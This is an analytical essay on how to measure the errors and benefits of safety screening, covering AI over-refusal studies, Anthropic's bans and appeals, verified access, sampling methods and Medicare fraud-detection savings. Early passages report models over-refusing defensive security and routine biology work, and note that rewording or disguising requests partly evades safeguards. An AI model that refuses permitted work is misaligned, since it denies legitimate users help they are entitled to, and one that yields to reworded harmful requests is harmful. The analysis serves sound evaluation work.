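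*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how word choice affected refusals of 2,390 requests from an American student competition in defending computer networks. Language models refused requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, two of a defender's most urgent tasks.

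The models refused users more often when they explained that they had permission. This makes some sense, because an attacker can make the same claim. But it leaves an honest defender with no way to clear up the misunderstanding within the conversation.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found a similar pattern in biology. AI agents refused many routine tasks, apparently because of their wording, and missed many dangerous tasks that the testers had disguised, for example by hiding a hazard in a file describing a protein's structure. If that holds for real misuse, the safeguard hinders honest biologists, while a well-informed criminal can partly avoid it by rewording requests. Both tests measured refusals by whole models or agents, not flags from a company's separate classifier.

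### Why Anthropic accepted the cost

Anthropic said it blocked so much biology on Fable 5 partly because of the danger of catastrophic misuse and partly because it wanted to release the model safely and as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards." In August, it added that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release for everybody by weeks or months.

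Programmers, lawyers and most other users thus got the model earlier, while biologists bore most of the burden. Anthropic can fairly reply that a delay would not have helped the biologists either, because they would have had no Fable 5 that summer. Under the broad safeguards, they could at least use it for other things and fall back on Opus 4.8 for biology.

That argument holds for a few weeks or months, then weakens. A temporary inconvenience becomes a lasting disadvantage if each new model is released with its own period of caution. Fable 5.1 came with a wide safety margin for cybersecurity, and Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers would keep blocking some benign uses. The argument is also little comfort to someone whose software fails in the middle of a job.

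### Verified access and its price

Anthropic mainly helps the professions it blocks most by relaxing its safeguards for verified applicants, through its security and life sciences programmes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. The security programme has included Opus 5.5 since October 2026.

Applicants give up some privacy. They have to identify themselves, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections in place. By default Anthropic also keeps their data, and its staff may review conversations that its systems flag. Some organisations that are already exempt from data retention can stay exempt.

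They also have to wait. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, with either a decision or a request for more information, and access to its Mythos models through an outside cloud company takes about five more. That delay is tolerable for a planned project, but not for a team that discovers an intruder on a Friday night and needs immediate help with malware, which the ordinary safeguards may interrupt.

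Some people can get only partial access, or none. Individuals, including independent researchers who hunt for software flaws, qualify only for the Defense level and need a paid plan. A security firm needs separate approval for each service in which it uses the relaxed model on a customer's systems, and Anthropic is not yet reviewing applications from firms that want to build the model into products. Anthropic also considers where an organisation operates, whether someone could force it to hand over its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. An honest researcher may therefore stay blocked because of a government's laws or an employer's clients. The life sciences programme is for research organisations, so a family doctor with a personal subscription doesn't qualify.

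False alarms can continue after approval. An administrator has to assign the access to each staff member, and the safeguards still apply to work outside the approved level. In April 2026, some Opus 4.7 users complained that exemptions Anthropic had granted them didn't work when they used the model through their own software.

A person's profession doesn't prove good intentions either. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. A programme that admitted every qualified biologist and then stopped monitoring them could have let such people in. Anthropic says it requires data retention in the cyber programme so that it can watch for misuse by members. A verified security researcher therefore usually gets fewer blocks in exchange for closer monitoring.

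## How to estimate how many flags are wrong

To estimate the harm from false alarms, we need to know how many there are. A detector's records don't show this, because a virologist's harmless question and a terrorist's dangerous one both appear as flags. Someone has to review the cases and decide which flags were right. The easiest way to find mistakes is to wait for people to complain, so companies that publish any data on mistakes usually publish data on appeals. Reviewing a random sample of cases takes more work but gives a much better estimate.

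### What appeals show

Anthropic lets people appeal when it closes their accounts. Its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety work, gives the number of bans, appeals and reversals for each half-year. The table uses the figures from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last three columns are calculated from the earlier ones.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate | Overturned bans as a share of all bans |
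|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that Anthropic reversed, rose from about 3% in 2025 to 10.6% in the first half of 2026. In the same half-year, Anthropic overturned about 0.4% of all its bans. Neither figure measures the share of bans that were wrong.

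The lower figure would be right only if everyone Anthropic wrongly banned had appealed and won, and the higher one only if the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned. About 11 million accounts had no appeal. A business that depends on Claude will almost certainly appeal, but a spammer may find it easier to open a new account, and someone who had tried Claude twice may not bother.

Suppose that reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The odds that an appeal comes from a wrongly banned user are then 42 to 356. Dividing those odds by how much likelier honest users are to appeal than rule-breakers gives the odds that any given ban was wrong:

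| Honest users' likelihood of appealing, compared with rule-breakers' | Share of bans that were wrong | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 1.2% | 130,000 |
| The same | 10.6% | 1.2 million |
| Half as high | 19% | 2.2 million |

The bottom row could describe a service where spammers use software to appeal every ban. Anthropic's published counts are consistent with all three rows.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they restored every legitimate account that appealed but also 5% of the rule-breaking ones, about 19,000 of the 42,000 reversals would be errors. If they rejected some appeals from legitimate users, the count of reversals would instead be too low as an estimate of wrong flags.

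Many of the bans may have nothing to do with misuse. In its two latest updates, Anthropic says it also closes accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules about which countries may use Claude. Someone who proves that he lives in a permitted country may get his account back, but his case is not evidence of how accurate the detectors for malware or biological weapons are. In the two earlier updates, Anthropic mentions only the Usage Policy, so the four periods may not be comparable. But the wording changed half a year before the overturn rate jumped, so the change doesn't explain the jump.

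Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. One faulty rule that closed thousands of legitimate accounts could have caused this, but so could more lenient reviewers. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes a similar case at Meta. In late 2024 the company's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy, who used to work as a data scientist on such systems, thinks Meta probably blocked more innocent posts than before. But he says we can't tell from appeals what share of its actions were wrong, because some people are much more willing to appeal than others.

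Anthropic's counts also leave out people who were wrongly flagged but kept their accounts. If a classifier wrongly sends a biologist's question to an older model, she has no ban to appeal. Even a perfect appeals process would therefore count only a small share of false alarms.

### Appeals and a random sample compared

Federal auditors have used both methods to study refusals of care in Medicare Advantage, the part of the programme that private insurers run. Medicare pays these insurers a fixed monthly amount for each patient, so they may profit by refusing care. The refusals are coverage decisions, not fraud flags, and their error rates don't carry over to fraud screening or to AI services. But they show how misleading appeals can be.

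The first study, HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018), counted 101.1 million denials between 2014 and 2016. Patients and health care providers appealed 1.1 million of them, about 1%. The insurers fully or partly reversed 75% of their own denials that they reconsidered, or about 649,000.

The second, HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), took a random sample of 500 denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. OIG dropped 70 that did not fit the study. Coding experts examined the other 430, and physicians read the medical records in the 162 cases that depended on whether the patient needed the treatment. OIG estimated that 13% of the denied requests for advance approval met Medicare's rules, as did 18%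 of the denied requests for payment for treatment already given.

Someone using the overturn rate to estimate the share of denials that were wrong would have guessed three quarters, which is at least four times too high. Dividing the reversals by all denials would have given 0.6%, which is at least 20 times too low. The comparison is rough, since the two studies cover different years and the second study covers fewer insurers, but those differences are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

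A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong. As OIG explains, an insurer may reject a claim because a referral is missing and then pay when the doctor sends it. A banned security researcher might likewise win an appeal by showing a contract Anthropic had never seen.

A small number of appeals doesn't prove that decisions are good either. CMS audited 140 insurance contracts in 2015 and found that 63 had sent denial letters with missing or incorrect information, which could have discouraged people from appealing. The insurers behind 18 contracts denied 2.4 million requests in 2016 and received only 1,838 appeals. An AI company could likewise reduce its appeals by explaining its bans badly or making the appeal form hard to find.

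The random sample also turned up mistakes insurers had overlooked. In one case, a computer selected the wrong tax number for a physiotherapy provider and rejected a $108 claim. The insurer found the fault only when OIG asked for the file, and said the fault might have affected 163 other claims.

Expert reviewers still need a clear rule to apply. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not had an X-ray first. Medicare has no such requirement, and the physicians thought the scan necessary, but CMS's guidance was too vague for OIG to say whether the insurer could add its own condition. Reviewers at an AI company would have the same trouble judging a question about growing viruses if the company had not decided which such questions to allow. For hard cases, OIG convened three physicians who had to agree on an answer, and an AI company could do something similar.

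### Two samples instead of one

To measure how well its detector works, an AI company needs a random sample of the cases the detector flagged and another of the cases it didn't flag.

Suppose a detector examines a million conversations and flags 1,000. Reviewers read 400 of the flagged conversations, chosen at random, and decide that 100 are misuse. The detector's precision is therefore about 25%, give or take four percentage points, and its 1,000 flags include about 250 cases of misuse.

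The margin of error depends mainly on how many cases the reviewers read, not on how many there are in total. A random sample of 400 from Anthropic's 11.4 million bans would give nearly the same precision as 400 from a much smaller set. At half an hour each, reading them would take 200 hours, which is little work for a company of that size, and the result would be far more useful than 398,000 appeals for estimating how many bans were wrong. The company would need to sort the sample by the reason for the ban, to keep mistakes about a user's country separate from mistakes about malware.

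Shi found that 57% of Medicare's recovery audit reviews in 2011 turned up no error, so the audit firms' algorithms had a precision of about 43%. But the firms did not read a random sample of the claims that the algorithms did not flag, so we can't tell from their reviews how many wrong payments the algorithms missed.

### The rule of three

Measuring how much misuse the detector misses is much harder, because a random sample of unflagged conversations will usually contain none. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the 999,000 conversations that the detector did not flag and find no misuse. The others may still contain some, but a simple calculation gives an upper limit on how much.

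1. Let p be the share of unflagged conversations that are misuse. The chance that one random conversation is harmless is 1 − p, so the chance that n of them are all harmless is (1 − p)^n.
2. Find the value of p that would make such a clean sample unlikely, say with a chance of only 5%. This means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

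Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 3,000, the upper limit is 3/3,000, so the company can say with 95% confidence that misuse makes up less than about 0.1% of the unflagged conversations. At any higher rate, a sample of 3,000 would contain no misuse less than 5% of the time.

One in 1,000 of 999,000 conversations would be about 1,000 missed cases, four times as many as the detector caught, so its recall could be anything from 20% to nearly 100%.

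To rule out rarer misuse, reviewers have to read far more:

| Rate of missed misuse to rule out | Conversations to read, if none is misuse | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 250,000 hours |

In the example, to show that the detector catches at least 80% of misuse, the company would have to rule out more than about 62 misses. That would take a sample of roughly 48,000 conversations with no misses in it. A detector that does catch at least 80% could still fail this test, because a sample that large could easily contain one or two of its misses, and the company would then have to read even more conversations.

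Anthropic's staff reviewed 62 of the contractor chats that had run without bioweapon filters and found no clearly concerning misuse. If those chats were a random sample, then by the rule of three the true rate of such misuse could still be as high as about 5%. If staff chose the most suspicious chats, the finding would be more reassuring, but the rule would not apply.

### Reading the riskier cases first

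A company can save effort with stratified sampling, which means dividing conversations into groups, reading a larger share of the groups most likely to contain misuse, and then correcting for the uneven sampling. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) found in simulations that trained classifiers can sort social media posts into such groups, which makes recall much easier to estimate.

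Suppose that 9,000 of the 999,000 unflagged conversations scored just below the detector's threshold. Reviewers read 2,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 990,000. They find 20 cases of misuse among the 2,000. Since they read two in every nine conversations in the near-threshold group, each case they found represents 4.5 cases in that group, which probably contains about 90 in total. A plain random sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations would have included only about 27 from this group, and probably none of its misuse cases.

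Reviewers find no misuse in a sample of 1,000 from the second group. If the whole group contains none, the detector caught 250 of 340 cases, a recall of about 74%. But the sample rules out only rates above 0.3%, so the group could contain almost 3,000 cases, and recall could be as low as 8%.

Risk-weighted sampling is therefore good at counting misuse that the detector nearly caught, but poor at finding schemes to which the detector gives low scores, because those conversations fall into the large group that reviewers rarely read. A company can reduce this problem by forming the groups with evidence other than the detector's scores, such as reports from victims or the scores of an unrelated model.

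AI can also do much of the reading, as Claude did when Anthropic searched its test transcripts. A model could review 300,000 conversations at a fraction of the cost of human reviewers. But if the model misses the same kinds of misuse as the detector, it will wrongly judge those conversations harmless too, so people still have to check some of its judgments, including those of "harmless".

### Misses that nobody looks for

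A company that reviews only flagged conversations never learns what it missed. Suppose criminals use a service to write 1,000 phishing messages, half in English and half in Portuguese. The detector catches 90% of the English messages and 2% of the Portuguese ones, and reviewers confirm all 460. As far as the company knows, its detector caught every phishing message, although its recall is 46%.

The company will also think that Portuguese phishing is rare, because it makes up only 10 of the 460 confirmed cases. If engineers train the next detector on those cases, it will learn from 450 English examples and 10 Portuguese ones, and may well repeat the mistake.

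CMS could make the same mistake when it judges each model in the Fraud Prevention System by the leads it produces. Complaints and tips could partly correct for this, because they come from people who do not know what the system flagged. If CMS recorded whether the system had also flagged the provider in each case confirmed from a tip, it could roughly estimate the system's recall. The estimate would probably overrepresent fraud that patients notice, such as charges for a catheter that never arrived, relative to slightly inflated bills.

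Outside evidence can also reveal categories of fraud that an agency has not considered. GAO's November 2026 audit, *Medicare*, compared CMS's list of weaknesses with the Inspector General's reports and found fraud risks that CMS had neither identified nor assessed. It also criticised CMS for not estimating how likely each risk was or how much damage it could do.

AI companies get less help of this kind. The victim of a romance scam usually doesn't know which model wrote the messages, or whether any did. That makes random samples of unflagged conversations more valuable to an AI company than to Medicare, but reviewing them intrudes on the privacy of people who have almost all done nothing suspicious. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, businesses keep their own conversations and Anthropic's staff cannot read them, so only the customer could draw such a sample.

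### Medicare's improper payment rate

Medicare does have a measure of improper payments that doesn't depend on flags. Each year CMS takes a random sample of claims, has reviewers compare them with the supporting records, and estimates how much of the programme's spending was improper. According to CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026), the estimate for traditional Medicare was 6.55%, or $28.83 billion, down from 7.66% the year before.

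CMS says its improper payment figure is not a measure of fraud. For most improper payments across the programmes in the fact sheet, paperwork was missing and the reviewer couldn't tell whether the payment was proper. If a surgeon performs a necessary operation and loses the records, the whole payment may count as improper even though nobody cheated. The total also includes underpayments.

The measure can also miss fraud. A dishonest clinic can write a false record to match a false claim, and a reviewer who sees only the documents may accept both. Payments to a sham supplier that sends no records will count as improper, but the statistics won't distinguish it from the disorganised surgeon. The rate could therefore fall because doctors improved their filing, even if fraud stayed the same or rose.

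Federal rules call the doubtful cases "unknown payments," which the HHS Office of Inspector General defines as payments that an agency can't classify because documents are missing or inadequate. An AI company that sampled conversations would need a similar category, because a reviewer often can't tell whether a user had permission to attack a server. Suppose 2 conversations in 10,000 are clearly misuse and 8 are doubtful. The base rate is then between 0.02% and 0.1%, and publishing only one end of that range would mislead readers.

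Some social media companies already publish a measure like this. Wei and colleagues note that Facebook labels a sample of the content its users see to estimate how much of it breaks the rules. They suspect that large companies use such figures internally to calculate recall. Facebook's task is easier in one respect, because many of its posts are public, while most chatbot conversations are private.

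### What European law asks companies to report

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish reports on content moderation, which includes removing material and closing accounts. For automated systems, the reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error." This appears to require the figures that appeals can't supply.

The law doesn't specify how to calculate them. Accuracy in the ordinary technical sense would be of little use to readers, because a detector that never flags anything scores close to 100% when misuse is rare. Wei and colleagues found that a simple classifier could reach 95% accuracy on their data because so few posts were harmful. They argue that "accuracy" in the law should mean precision and recall, since precision shows how much legitimate speech a company removes and recall shows how much harmful material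 it leaves up. They warn that without such a rule, each company can choose the measure that makes it look best.

Davy is harsher and calls the accuracy information that companies have supplied so far essentially meaningless. He thinks the law mostly requires counts of removals and complaints because companies already published them before it existed. When outside experts asked Facebook in 2019 for precision and recall, it replied that ambiguous cases would complicate the figures. That is true, but companies use the same figures internally, and reporting a range can allow for ambiguous cases.

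The EU has since introduced a common reporting template. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* says that people can now easily compare how many moderation decisions different platforms make. But a high number can result from good detection, many violations or many mistakes.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of the Claude.ai website that fall under the law. The overview describes classifiers that look for violations, a system that compares uploaded images with known child abuse material, and the blocking of illegal web addresses by Anthropic's search supplier. The overview gives no error rate and refers readers to separate spreadsheets for the data. Those spreadsheets can't show how often Fable 5's safeguards are wrong, because Anthropic released that model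 six months after the reporting period ended.

OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and error, but the section gives no error rate. It says that experts regularly check the work of the staff who review violations. For automated moderation of GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can share, it reports that a new model improved by 42% on an internal test. The test measured the area under the precision-recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 that summarises precision at every level of recall. The report doesn't give the starting score, so the rise could have been from 0.10 to 0.14 or from 0.50 to 0.71. OpenAI also says that human raters periodically check the systems' outputs. If those outputs are a random sample, the company already has the data to estimate precision.

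OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains some of the counting behind the data, which is in separate templates. OpenAI puts warnings in the same category as suspensions, and if it takes two actions over one piece of content, it counts both. Anyone who divides successful appeals by the number of "suspensions" is therefore including people who only received a warning in that number.

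Google's report for the first half of 2025 is about Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube. Its chatbot, Gemini, is not on the list.

OpenAI may soon have to disclose more. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported in August that the European Commission had classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, services in that class must undergo independent audits every year, and regulators can demand their data. Davy thinks these extra duties, and a rule giving approved researchers access to data, are the most likely way to obtain precision and recall figures from the largest companies. The duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Anthropic calculated that it had far fewer in the six months to October 2025.

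## How to count what screening achieves

A company that knows how many of its flags are correct still doesn't know how much good they do. Medicare should find this easier to measure than most organisations, because every false claim it refuses to pay saves a known sum. The 2010 law behind the Fraud Prevention System (FPS) required CMS to report the system's savings for each of its first three years, and OIG to certify that the estimates were reasonable. OIG certified the savings for the second and third years. In both years, less than 30% of the savings CMS had identified was money it could expect to recover or avoid paying.

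### The first year

CMS's *Report to Congress Fraud Prevention System First Implementation Year* (2012) estimated that the system saved $115.4 million between July 2011 and June 2012, or about $3.30 for every dollar it cost. The largest item, $68.2 million, was the estimated value of cases that contractors had referred to law enforcement. CMS did not yet know how much money those cases would bring in.

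OIG could not determine whether the figures were accurate. According to HHS OIG's *The Department of Health and Human Services Has Implemented Predictive Analytics Technologies*, CMS left out some amounts the law required, its data were inconsistent, and some of its assumptions were invalid. For example, CMS did not track which source had led to each recovery, so it could not report how much of the money it recovered was due to FPS.

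HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Identified Millions in Medicare Savings* (2014) lists the changes that the auditors had asked for, mainly to how CMS counted savings from expelling providers. CMS used an expelled provider's past claims to estimate what it would have paid that provider over the next 12 months, and counted that amount as savings. OIG objected that some of the past services might have been legitimate. If an expelled surgeon had performed some necessary operations, patients will still need such operations, and Medicare will pay another surgeon for them.

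OIG also pointed out that Medicare might eventually pay some of the claims its automated checks had denied. OIG told CMS to compare its own records of denials and suspensions with the contractors' records, and to include indirect and other costs that CMS had left out.

CMS replied that it was considering a corrective factor for "legitimate services and claims overturned on appeal." Without one, the savings estimate includes false alarms. If CMS wrongly denies a $10,000 claim and the provider wins the money back on appeal, the $10,000 still counts as savings.

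### From identified to adjusted savings

By the second year, CMS had developed these corrections, and it began to report two totals. Identified savings, also called unadjusted savings, are the full amounts attached to the actions that FPS helped bring about. Adjusted savings are the part that CMS can reasonably expect to recover or avoid paying. In HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (2015), the auditors calculated the third year's return, for 2014, in four steps:

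1. They started with the $586 million that contractors had reported as FPS savings.
2. They removed actions to which FPS had contributed nothing. This left $454.0 million in identified savings.
3. They multiplied each remaining amount by an adjustment factor, the share that CMS's past experience suggested it would really recover or avoid paying. This left $133.2 million in adjusted savings.
4. They divided the adjusted savings by the system's cost that year, $46.9 million, to get a return of $2.84 per dollar. At a return of $1, the system would only have paid for itself.

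The adjustment factor depends on the action CMS took:

| Action | Identified savings, 2014 | Share kept | Adjusted savings, 2014 | Share kept in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment suspensions | $9.8 million | 96% | $9.5 million | 97% |
| Automatic denials set up by contractors | $1.5 million | 78% | $1.1 million | 73% |
| Claims that FPS rejected directly | $6.0 million | 67% | $4.0 million | – |
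| Prepayment reviews | $24.0 million | 59% | $14.2 million | 69% |
| Revocations | $135.6 million | 55% | $75.2 million | 36% |
| Overpayments to recover | $134.8 million | 15% | $20.8 million | 16% |
| Law enforcement referrals | $142.3 million | 6% | $8.4 million | 6% |
| Total | $454.0 million | 29% | $133.2 million | 26% |

CMS can expect to keep most of the money it has not yet paid out, but to get back little of what it has.

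Of the $210.7 million in savings identified in the second year (October 2012 to September 2013), HHS OIG certified that $54.2 million remained after adjustment, a return of $1.34 for each dollar spent. CMS had not shown that it had already recovered any of this money. In both years, more than half of the adjusted savings came from revocations, and that share was still a forecast of what expelled providers would have billed.

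Part of the improvement in the third year came from the higher factor for revocations. The factors vary by type of provider, and OIG found them consistent with the year before, so the overall factor probably rose because CMS had expelled a different mix of providers. If CMS had again counted 36% of the savings from revocations, the return would have been about $2.28 instead of $2.84.

Nobody published adjusted savings for the first year. Applying the second year's adjustment factors to the first year's savings gives about $34 million, even when the $11.1 million that CMS attributed to changes in providers' behaviour is counted in full. FPS cost $34.7 million in the first year, so on this rough estimate it about broke even.

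### Which savings belong to FPS

To exclude savings that FPS had not helped produce, OIG had to look at how each investigation began. In one case, FPS flagged a provider in June 2011, but the contractor did not open an investigation. Thirteen months later, a patient complained that the provider was falsifying claims, and the contractor investigated. It credited the resulting action to FPS, although it found no evidence that the earlier flag had influenced the investigation.

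In another case, a contractor had found a provider through its own data analysis and was already taking action when an analyst noticed an FPS lead on the same provider. The analyst added the lead to the file, and the contractor reported $981,000 in FPS savings.

CMS disputed some of these decisions and wanted credit for another $39.4 million in the second year, including more than $3 million from one referral. About that referral, CMS said that new information from FPS had prompted an interview with the provider, but the contractor told OIG in writing that the lead had not affected its investigation. OIG refused to certify $221 million of the $885 million that contractors reported over two years, according to HHS OIG's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Performance Measures* (2017).

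Even the certified savings may overstate what FPS achieved. If an FPS lead contributed to an investigation, OIG attributed all the savings to FPS because it could not divide them among the sources. In one investigation that other sources had started, FPS identified two more suspicious providers, and the full $16 million counted as FPS savings. About $47 million of the adjusted savings for 2014 came from existing investigations that FPS had contributed to. Some of those investigations would probably have succeeded without FPS, though perhaps later.

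CMS also could not tell which models had produced the savings. FPS had 89 models at the end of 2015, and it could not trace an action back to the model that had led to the investigation. CMS instead looked at the share of each model's leads that contractors thought worth investigating.

This measure can rank the less effective model higher. Suppose two models each produce 100 leads. Contractors investigate 60 of the first model's leads and take action on 5, and investigate 30 of the second model's leads and take action on 20. CMS's measure would rank the first model higher, although the second led to four times as many actions.

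The feedback contractors gave CMS on the models also included the savings OIG had refused to certify. CMS officials said they had told contractors to reclassify those savings, but some contractors said they had not been told to.

OIG recommended comparing identified and adjusted savings when judging a model. If a model finds large overpayments but CMS recovers little of the money, the model may be flagging providers too late. CMS agreed to use both measures. In March 2017 it launched a new version of FPS, designed to trace each action to the models that prompted it.

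### Why so little money came back

OIG later examined the two kinds of action with the lowest factors, overpayment recoveries and law enforcement referrals. Over the second and third years, these actions accounted for $385.9 million in identified savings, but CMS expected to get back only $39.2 million, about 10%. HHS OIG's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Its Processes* (2019) gives several reasons. By the time the firms that collect Medicare's debts asked for the money, some providers had closed, run out of money or disappeared. Others had stopped billing Medicare, so there were no new payments to deduct the debt from. The collectors thought they could have recovered more if investigators had sent them the cases sooner.

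In one case, a contractor sent a $1.8 million overpayment for collection in November 2014. The provider was no longer receiving Medicare payments by December, and it repaid nothing. CMS still counted the full $1.8 million as identified savings.

In another case, CMS counted a $5.5 million overpayment as identified savings from FPS, but the provider appealed and had it reduced by $3.8 million. Most of those savings therefore came from a demand that Medicare could not uphold, and a larger error would have raised the total further.

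CMS also had no standard way to value referrals to law enforcement. One contractor multiplied about $970,000 in payments to a provider by 65%, the share of claims denied in an earlier, limited review, to get about $630,000 in suspected improper payments. The identified savings still included that $630,000 even though law enforcement declined the case and the contractor then examined it more closely and found overpayments of about $4,000.

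CMS nevertheless told OIG that it would decide whether to expand FPS based mainly on identified savings. It argued that recovering money depends on many other processes, and that FPS also deters fraud and helps investigators work together. The first point is reasonable if the question is whether a model finds the right people, since a lead can be correct even if the money can't be recovered. But CMS was deciding whether to spend more on FPS, and money it can't collect doesn't help cover that cost. OIG replied that CMS should base the decision mainly on adjusted savings.

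### The fourth year's $11.50

The legal duty to certify ended with the third year. For 2015, CMS's *Fraud Prevention System Return on Investment* reports savings of $654.8 million and a return of about $11.50 per dollar. Both are based on identified savings, and the paper gives no adjusted figure. The table shows how the choice of savings changes the return:

| Period | Identified savings | Adjusted savings | Cost | Return on identified savings | Return on adjusted savings |
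|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011–June 2012 | $115.4 million | Not published | $34.7 million | $3.30 | Not published |
| October 2012–September 2013 | $210.7 million | $54.2 million | $40.5 million | $5.20 | $1.34 |
| 2014 | $454.0 million | $133.2 million | $46.9 million | $9.70 | $2.84 |
| 2015 | $654.8 million | Not published | $57.1 million | $11.50 | Not published |

Measured by identified savings, the return rose by less than a fifth in a year. Comparing OIG's $2.84 with CMS's $11.50 would wrongly suggest that it had quadrupled.

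CMS says it used the same methodology as in the two previous years, which OIG had certified. But OIG had certified an adjusted total as well as the identified one, and it certified none of the 2015 savings. CMS's paper also raises the second year's total to $250.1 million by adding back the $39.4 million that OIG had rejected.

Overpayments referred for recovery rose by $241.6 million in 2015, more than the total increase in identified savings. In 2014, CMS had expected to recover only about 15% of such overpayments. Applying the 2014 adjustment factors to every item for 2015 gives adjusted savings of about $198 million, a return of about $3.50 per dollar spent, so FPS would still have more than paid for itself if those factors held.

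### The $11.9 billion

The latest savings figures cover all fraud cases that the program integrity contractors handled, whether or not FPS was involved. GAO reports CMS's estimate that these cases prevented $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments in fiscal years 2022 to 2024:

| Action | Reported savings | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Revocations and deactivations | $7,962 million | Projected payments avoided |
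| Payment suspensions | $2,579 million | Projected payments avoided |
| Overpayment recoveries | $652 million | Excess payments to providers |
| Law enforcement referrals | $554 million | Amounts that courts may order |
| Automated denials | $132 million | Claims denied |
| Prepayment reviews | $27 million | Claims denied after review |
| Total | $11,906 million | |

The first two rows add up to $10.5 billion, so about 89% of the total is projected cost avoidance. According to GAO, CMS has improved its calculations since OIG's 2019 review, but GAO did not independently corroborate the estimates.

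One case accounts for much of the total savings. CMS expelled or deactivated 170 providers in 2023 and 214 in 2024, but the savings from these actions rose from $388 million to $7.2 billion. About $7 billion of the 2024 figure came from revocations not linked to FPS, and CMS officials told GAO that most of it involved the urinary catheter suppliers. Cases linked to FPS accounted for $2.1 billion over the three years, or 17% of the total.

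CMS committed an average of $137 million a year to the contractors, or about $411 million over the period. The $11.9 billion is therefore a return of about $29 per dollar, or about $2 without the projections and possible court awards. Neither figure is a proper return on investment, because the contracts also cover Medicaid work and CMS has other costs. The higher figure counts forecasts as money already in hand, and the lower one includes almost nothing for stopping the catheter suppliers.

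### What Medicare would have paid anyway

To know what a revocation saved, CMS would need to know what would have happened without it. Suppose that Medicare paid a clinic $1.2 million last year and then expelled it. CMS's 2012 method would put the savings at $1.2 million, but the true figure could be much lower:

1. A third of the clinic's services were legitimate, and its patients now get them elsewhere at Medicare's expense. This leaves $800,000.
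2. Without FPS, a patient's complaint would have led CMS to expel the clinic six months later anyway. This leaves $400,000.
3. The owner buys another clinic and collects $100,000 in false claims before CMS notices. This leaves $300,000.

CMS introduced its adjustment factor for revocations to deal with the first problem, but the factor does not solve the second, because nobody can observe what would have happened that year if FPS had not flagged the clinic.

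Savings are especially hard to estimate for sudden fraud schemes. If a supplier bills $50 million in a month and plans to vanish, projecting that month over a year gives $600 million in savings, most of which the supplier would never have tried to steal. But if CMS stops a new supplier in its first week, the billing history may be too short to show how much it intended to take.

The catheter case requires less guesswork, because the suppliers had already submitted more than $4 billion in claims when CMS withheld the money. Someone else might still have stopped them. Many private insurers that cover patients' share of Medicare bills had identified suppliers in the scheme through their own checks, and some had withheld payment. Medicare would probably have noticed eventually, but it might have paid out billions first.

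CMS has a good case for counting avoided payments despite these problems. If only recovered money counted, a programme would get credit for paying a false claim and recovering a tenth of it, but none for stopping the claim before payment. In its first-year report, CMS says the right question is what it would have paid, then and later, if FPS had not flagged the claim. It adds that private insurers estimate savings in a similar way, though its evidence for this came from the consulting firm Accenture.

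CMS also left deterrence out of its estimate because it could not measure the effect. Some people may have decided not to defraud Medicare because they thought FPS would catch them. Such effects can be large. In Shi's study of hospital audits, most of the savings came from hospitals admitting fewer patients, and a count of recovered money would have missed those savings.

Shi could compare neighbouring hospitals that faced different numbers of audits, but researchers had no such comparison for FPS. The 2010 law had allowed CMS to begin in the ten states with the most fraud and cover the rest of the country by 2014. CMS instead launched the system everywhere at once. This brought any benefits to the other states sooner, but a gradual launch would have let researchers check whether suspicious billing fell faster in states with FPS than in those without it.

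### Bans, blocked requests and case studies

AI companies' enforcement figures resemble identified savings, except that they aren't in dollars. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 measure how often it closed accounts, but not how much misuse it prevented.

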